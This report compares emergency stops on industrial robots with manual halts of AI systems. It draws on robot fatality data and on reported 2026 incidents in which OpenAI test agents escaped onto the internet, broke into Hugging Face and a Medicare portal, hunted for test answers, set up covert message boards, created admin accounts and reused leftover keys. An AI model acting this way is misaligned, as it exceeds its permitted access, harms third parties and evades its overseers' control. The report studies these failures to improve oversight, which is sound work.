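At least 24 of the 41 people (59%) died during robot maintenance. The descriptions specify the type of maintenance for 17 of these deaths, and 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. People may hope to finish these short jobs without shutting everything down.

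The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017. Better records may explain much of the rise. The register allowed much longer descriptions from 2011 on, and the share of descriptions that named the type of robot rose from 53% to 91%.

Layne summarises several NIOSH investigations that fit the sequence described above. One worker died after someone accidentally triggered a light sensor and a robotic platform moved. Another was on top of a robot, looking for maintenance tools, when the injection moulding machine automatically began its next cycle. A third was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed him. Nobody deliberately started the robot in any of these cases, so the victims had no reason to expect it to move.

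*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the death of a man in a die-casting plant in July 1984. He had been a die-cast operator for 15 years, and many considered him one of the best at working with the plant's two robots. Despite this experience, he entered a robot's area without shutting off or locking out its power, and the back of the robot pinned him against a fixed "safety pole". Neither he nor his co-workers seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole, according to *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a report in the CDC's weekly bulletin, MMWR.

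NIOSH thought this was the first robot death in the country, but Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm hit a man at a car plant. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes.

Data on severe injuries show a similar pattern. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mainly broke legs and feet. The researchers recommend guards and systems that can detect a single hand or foot. They also ask for more detailed accident reports, which would make it easier to learn whether a stop was within reach.

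Most robot injuries are much less serious. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved at most seven days off work and only one led to death benefits. A search of OSHA's accident records for the word "robot", reported in *Robot Accident Investigation*, returned 43 accidents with 29 deaths, so anyone who used only those records would think that most robot accidents are fatal.

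The robot had power in 72% of the 724 Ohio claims where reviewers could tell. A working emergency stop might have helped in some of these. But 31% of all the Ohio claims were for overexertion or for falls, slips and trips, which stopping the robot would rarely prevent. A stop in the wrong place can also lead someone into danger. In one case, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

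### How an enabling device changes what the worker has to do

Programmers and troubleshooters often need the robot to move while they stand next to it, so they can't use lockout. For this work, teach pendants have an enabling device as well as an emergency stop. The worker squeezes a switch to its middle position and holds it there while pressing another button to move the robot. The robot stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder.

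*Emergency Stop Switch and Enabling Switch*, by Nobuhiro, Hidaka and colleagues, explains why an enabling switch needs three positions. A startled person may drop the pendant or clench it. A simple switch that is on when pressed and off when released lets the robot keep moving if the person clenches it. A three-position switch stops the robot in both cases.

The researchers, who work for the Japanese switch maker IDEC Izumi, compare the two devices in several situations:

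| Situation | Emergency stop | Enabling device |
|---|---|---|
| Worker notices the danger only at the last moment | Probably too late | Stops the robot |
| Worker notices the danger fairly early | Stops the robot | May stop it |
| Worker sees that someone else is in danger | Stops the robot | May stop it |
| Worker faints | Doesn't help | Stops the robot |
| Machine or workpiece is about to be damaged | Stops the robot | May stop it |

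They conclude that a pendant needs both. That is reasonable, but the table gives the reasoning of a company that sells these switches, not experimental results. That reasoning assumes that a startled worker's grip changes, but if the worker freezes and the grip stays the same, the robot keeps moving.

No one appears to have published a test of how startled people use a three-position switch. The closest is probably the Japanese experiment with the robot that moved the wrong way, if Helander and Karwan are right that the volunteers stopped it by letting go of a button. But that button had only two positions, so the experiment can't show whether people would clench a three-position switch hard enough to stop the robot.

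A useful test would surprise people while they were busy programming and count how many let go of the switch, clenched it or did neither. It would need many volunteers, because even if all 30 people in a test stopped the robot, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Researchers would also have to vary the force needed to clench the switch. If it takes too much force, some people won't stop the robot. If it takes too little, the robot will keep stopping during normal work, and people may look for ways to defeat the switch.

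For someone who notices the danger and decides to stop the robot, the device saves only the time needed to reach a button. In Fukaya's experiment that was about 0.3 seconds, during which a robot moving at 25 cm per second travels 7.5 cm. The gain is modest, though it could matter to a programmer whose face is 20 cm from the arm.

The bigger advantage is that the robot shouldn't be able to move while nobody is holding the switch. If a programmer puts down the pendant to adjust a part with both hands, a colleague can't start the robot by mistake, provided it stays in manual mode and its controls work. An emergency stop gives the same protection only if the worker remembers to press it first and nobody resets it.

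An enabling device mainly protects the person holding it. A second worker in the robot's area depends on the first one noticing the danger, unless each has a switch and the robot can move only when both switches are held. The device also doesn't protect people who enter the area without a pendant while the robot is in automatic mode. Many of the workers in Layne's study who died while clearing jams or cleaning sensors were probably in that position, and an interlocked gate or lockout would have protected them better than either device on the pendant.

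## What does this evidence suggest about stopping AI systems by hand?

A manual stop on an AI system, like one on a machine, protects people only if somebody notices the danger and halts the system before the harm occurs. In two incidents in 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. Some of the damage took only minutes, but people usually had hours or days to act and either didn't notice or didn't stop the agents.

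### The EU's "stop" button rule

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

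The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists late technical standards among the difficulties that made changes necessary.

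The Omnibus removed machines that contain AI from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. Similar requirements must instead be added to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. In the meantime, an industrial robot that uses AI will normally still need an ordinary emergency stop.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't say how quickly a system must halt or where the stop control must be, whereas the US rule for rubber mills limits how far the rolls may turn after someone trips the stop. Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a button that always worked too late might break the law. Overseers must also be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, which matters at least as much as the button. But these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it's unclear how strictly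 regulators will interpret that phrase.

The duty probably wouldn't have covered either of the OpenAI incidents, even without the delay. It applies to systems that a company supplies to a "deployer" (an organisation that uses them), and OpenAI was running these agents internally.

### Harm too fast to stop

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Some of the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tests. OpenAI later published a technical report that gives the times of the main events.

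At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face. Three minutes later, one of Hugging Face's servers returned confidential settings. By 05:04, agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials where other agents could use them.

Nobody could realistically have prevented the first leak by hand after the upload. A person would have had to spot the file among everything else on the site, understand what it did and block it within three minutes.

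Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the whole attack. Spread evenly over two days, that is about one every 10 seconds. A worker at a press has less time to react but has to judge only one kind of movement. Someone watching these agents would have had 10 seconds to judge each of thousands of different actions, some of which looked harmless on their own.

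Destroying data can be even faster. Suppose a coding agent has permission to delete a company's files and removes 1,000 a second. If the user takes 10 seconds to notice the command, read it and click "stop", the agent will have deleted 10,000 files. A bigger button would not help much, but if the software held every deletion for an hour before carrying it out, the user could take 10 seconds, or even 10 minutes, without losing any files.

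The hold works like the body bar on a rubber mill, which stops the rolls before a hand can reach the gap between them. Other options are to require a person's approval before each deletion, or to give the agent no permission to delete. Approval can fail because a user who has approved 200 harmless deletions may approve the next one without reading it.

### Harm noticed too late

The agents had been on the internet for three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. They first reached it at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before the server leaked its settings. If someone had noticed and stopped the tests on the first or second day, the break-in would probably not have happened.

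| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI noticed | When a halt began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took over a software service inside OpenAI | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 19 July, after a separate alert |
| Read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets | 19 July, 14:43 | 19 July, 12:03 (first alert) | 19 July, 17:37 |
| Broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | No halt reported |

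In the Medicare case, a stop button would have made no difference, because nobody was aware of a problem until long afterwards. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

1. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), the agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data.
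2. By 12 August, up to 54 days later, OpenAI had recorded the incident. It found the break-in while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs.
3. On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address for tip-offs from the public.
4. The agency's security team opened the email about 35 hours after it arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

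OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the delay would have been just as long if the agent had taken something more sensitive, unless the theft had set off an alarm.

### Who could have pressed the stop?

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents in one of the cybersecurity tests. The agents were also using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

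They had noticed the danger and could have asked for a halt, but OpenAI's account of that day doesn't explain why they didn't. They may have hesitated, as machine operators do when a needless stop would be costly, or they may not have understood how serious the activity was. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

People who knew about the problem also didn't always pass on what mattered. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't grasp how significant the agents' communication was. Someone who sees a machine catch a colleague usually knows at once what is wrong, but here the team with the authority to act was not the one that had the evidence.

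A halt on 27 June might not have been enough. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. As in machine maintenance, the halt helped only until somebody restarted the system. OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI halted the tests on 19 July, but slowly. An alert at 12:03 UTC flagged unusual activity by accounts in its research systems. At 14:43, agents were reading the 956 secrets, which included passwords and keys for other systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. To protect the secrets, they would have had to act within 2 hours and 40 minutes of it.

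These intervals come from OpenAI's own report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, reviewed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore doesn't cover the halt.

Hugging Face had no way to stop the agents at their source because they were running on OpenAI's computers, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI didn't know either until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

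### A halt that worked

Hugging Face was still able to shut the agents out of its own systems. It closed the route they had used, removed their access, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

It is unclear how long Hugging Face took to stop the attack. It did so two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. If both are right, Hugging Face detected it almost immediately, around Saturday 11 July. But on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

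Perhaps software flagged the attack at the weekend and people acted on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which would make sense if a weekend alert had not reached anyone quickly. The dates may also be slightly off, since Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that later edits to Hugging Face's account corrected the length of the attack.

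Shutting the agents out limited the harm but didn't prevent it. Early on 13 July, agents had already downloaded some of Hugging Face's private source code. Similarly, in the punch-press accident at Nam Pac, the stop came too late to prevent the injury but probably kept it from getting worse. Agents in OpenAI's tests also remained active elsewhere and were breaking into OpenAI's own systems six days later.

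### What keeps running after a halt

An AI system can have a long run-down time, because it may be running in many places at once. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and blocked the test completely the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of experimental models involved. On 29 July, ten days after the halt began, OpenAI found and shut down another saved version of the model that was still in light use.

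ISO's rule that an emergency stop should normally act on the whole machine is hard to apply to AI systems. Factory workers can see where a machine ends, but to stop an AI model, a company needs an up-to-date list of every copy and every task that uses it. It has to make that list before the emergency.

The effects of an agent's actions can also continue after the agent is stopped. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 folders that agents had used for messages. Agents had also replaced a trusted software package with one of their own. Later tests could have run that package automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

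On 19 July, agents using a different experimental model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping every earlier agent would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed the keys and code. The nearest equivalent on a machine is the pressure left in a hydraulic cylinder after someone presses the emergency stop, although another machine can't use that pressure to gain access.

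Models may also keep habits they learned in training. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained while the old one was available. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by then, so the old messages were gone. It's plausible that the models had learned to look for ways to communicate, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. If they had, halting a run and deleting its files wouldn't remove the habit, and OpenAI would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

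### How far does the comparison with machines go?

The comparison with machinery makes manual stops for AI look less effective than they are in one respect. Most of the machines discussed earlier give a person a few seconds at most to react, whereas an AI system may need days of preparation before it does serious damage. In that case, reaction time and the distance to a button hardly matter, and a person can spend an hour investigating an alert, ask colleagues for advice, and still stop the system in time.

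Some harm from AI is also easier to undo than an injury. A company can replace stolen credentials or restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can undo a crushed hand. When someone copies data, the harm is more like an injury, because the owner can't make other people forget what they learned.

In other respects, the comparison with machinery makes manual stops for AI look better than they are. A trapped worker shouts and a jammed machine makes a strange noise, but an AI agent copying files may give no sign that anyone would notice without special software. The person at risk may also have no access to the stop, or may not even know that the system exists.

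A machine doesn't interfere with its own stop button, but an AI agent with access to monitoring tools might be able to silence an alarm. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), though that doesn't mean the agents switched it off. The alarm and the stop should therefore run on systems that the agent can't reach.

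Like accident registers, the evidence about AI probably leaves out most successful stops, because companies have little reason to report them. All the incidents here involve one developer. Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during tests, and those companies may have responded much faster or slower.

### Manual stops or automatic limits?

When EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, they delayed the stop-button requirement but kept it. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant especially for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which is similar to the role ISO gives emergency stops. OpenAI also wants people to keep the final say, and its plans after the July incident include clarifying who may pause or terminate an AI system that misbehaves.

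The best argument for a manual stop is that a person can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw. An automatic limit blocks only what its designers or their trained software can recognise. It can also block the wrong people. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards rejected its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model it could run itself. Factory workers who bypass an oversensitive light beam are solving a similar problem, though Hugging Face's workaround didn't leave anyone less protected.

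Critics of human oversight doubt that people will notice a problem or judge it correctly. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a speaker named Walter warns that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human is watching. humanxai (2026) summarises an analysis by Melanie Fink, who points to evidence that limited attention and too much trust in machines make human oversight less effective. These are reasons not to rely on a person alone, and they fit the robot experiments, in which a second task slowed people down.

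OpenAI's own tests offer some support for automatic limits. The company uses an automatic review system in its products but had not used it in the July tests. When it ran the system on records of some of the agents' activity, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a separate test, the experimental setup that led to the attack was over 100 times as likely to produce break-ins as one with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The ChatGPT setup would be like a good machine guard, which prevents most emergencies instead of stopping them halfway.

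OpenAI produced both results itself, after it knew what to look for. It also doesn't say how many harmless actions the review system would have flagged. Even a very low rate of false alarms could be a problem at this scale. If the system wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms. If each one paused an agent until a person had checked it, staff might soon start approving flagged runs without looking.

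For harm that takes minutes or less, the machinery evidence clearly supports automatic limits, because training cannot make a person fast enough. For harm that takes days, automatic limits and human decisions work best together. Software monitors the agent continuously and pauses it when something looks wrong, and a person decides whether to restart it. A delay is then safer because the agent stays paused while the person thinks. On 19 July, an automatic pause at the first alert would have let the responders take the same five and a half hours without exposing the secrets, provided the pause covered the right agents.

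Developers could find out how well their manual stops work by staging emergencies. Few factories can safely do this with real machines, but an AI company can have an agent break a rule in a closed test system with fake data. It could then measure how long staff take to halt the agent, and count the copies still running an hour later. Staff shouldn't know which alerts are drills, or they will react unrealistically fast, like the forewarned volunteers in the robot experiments.
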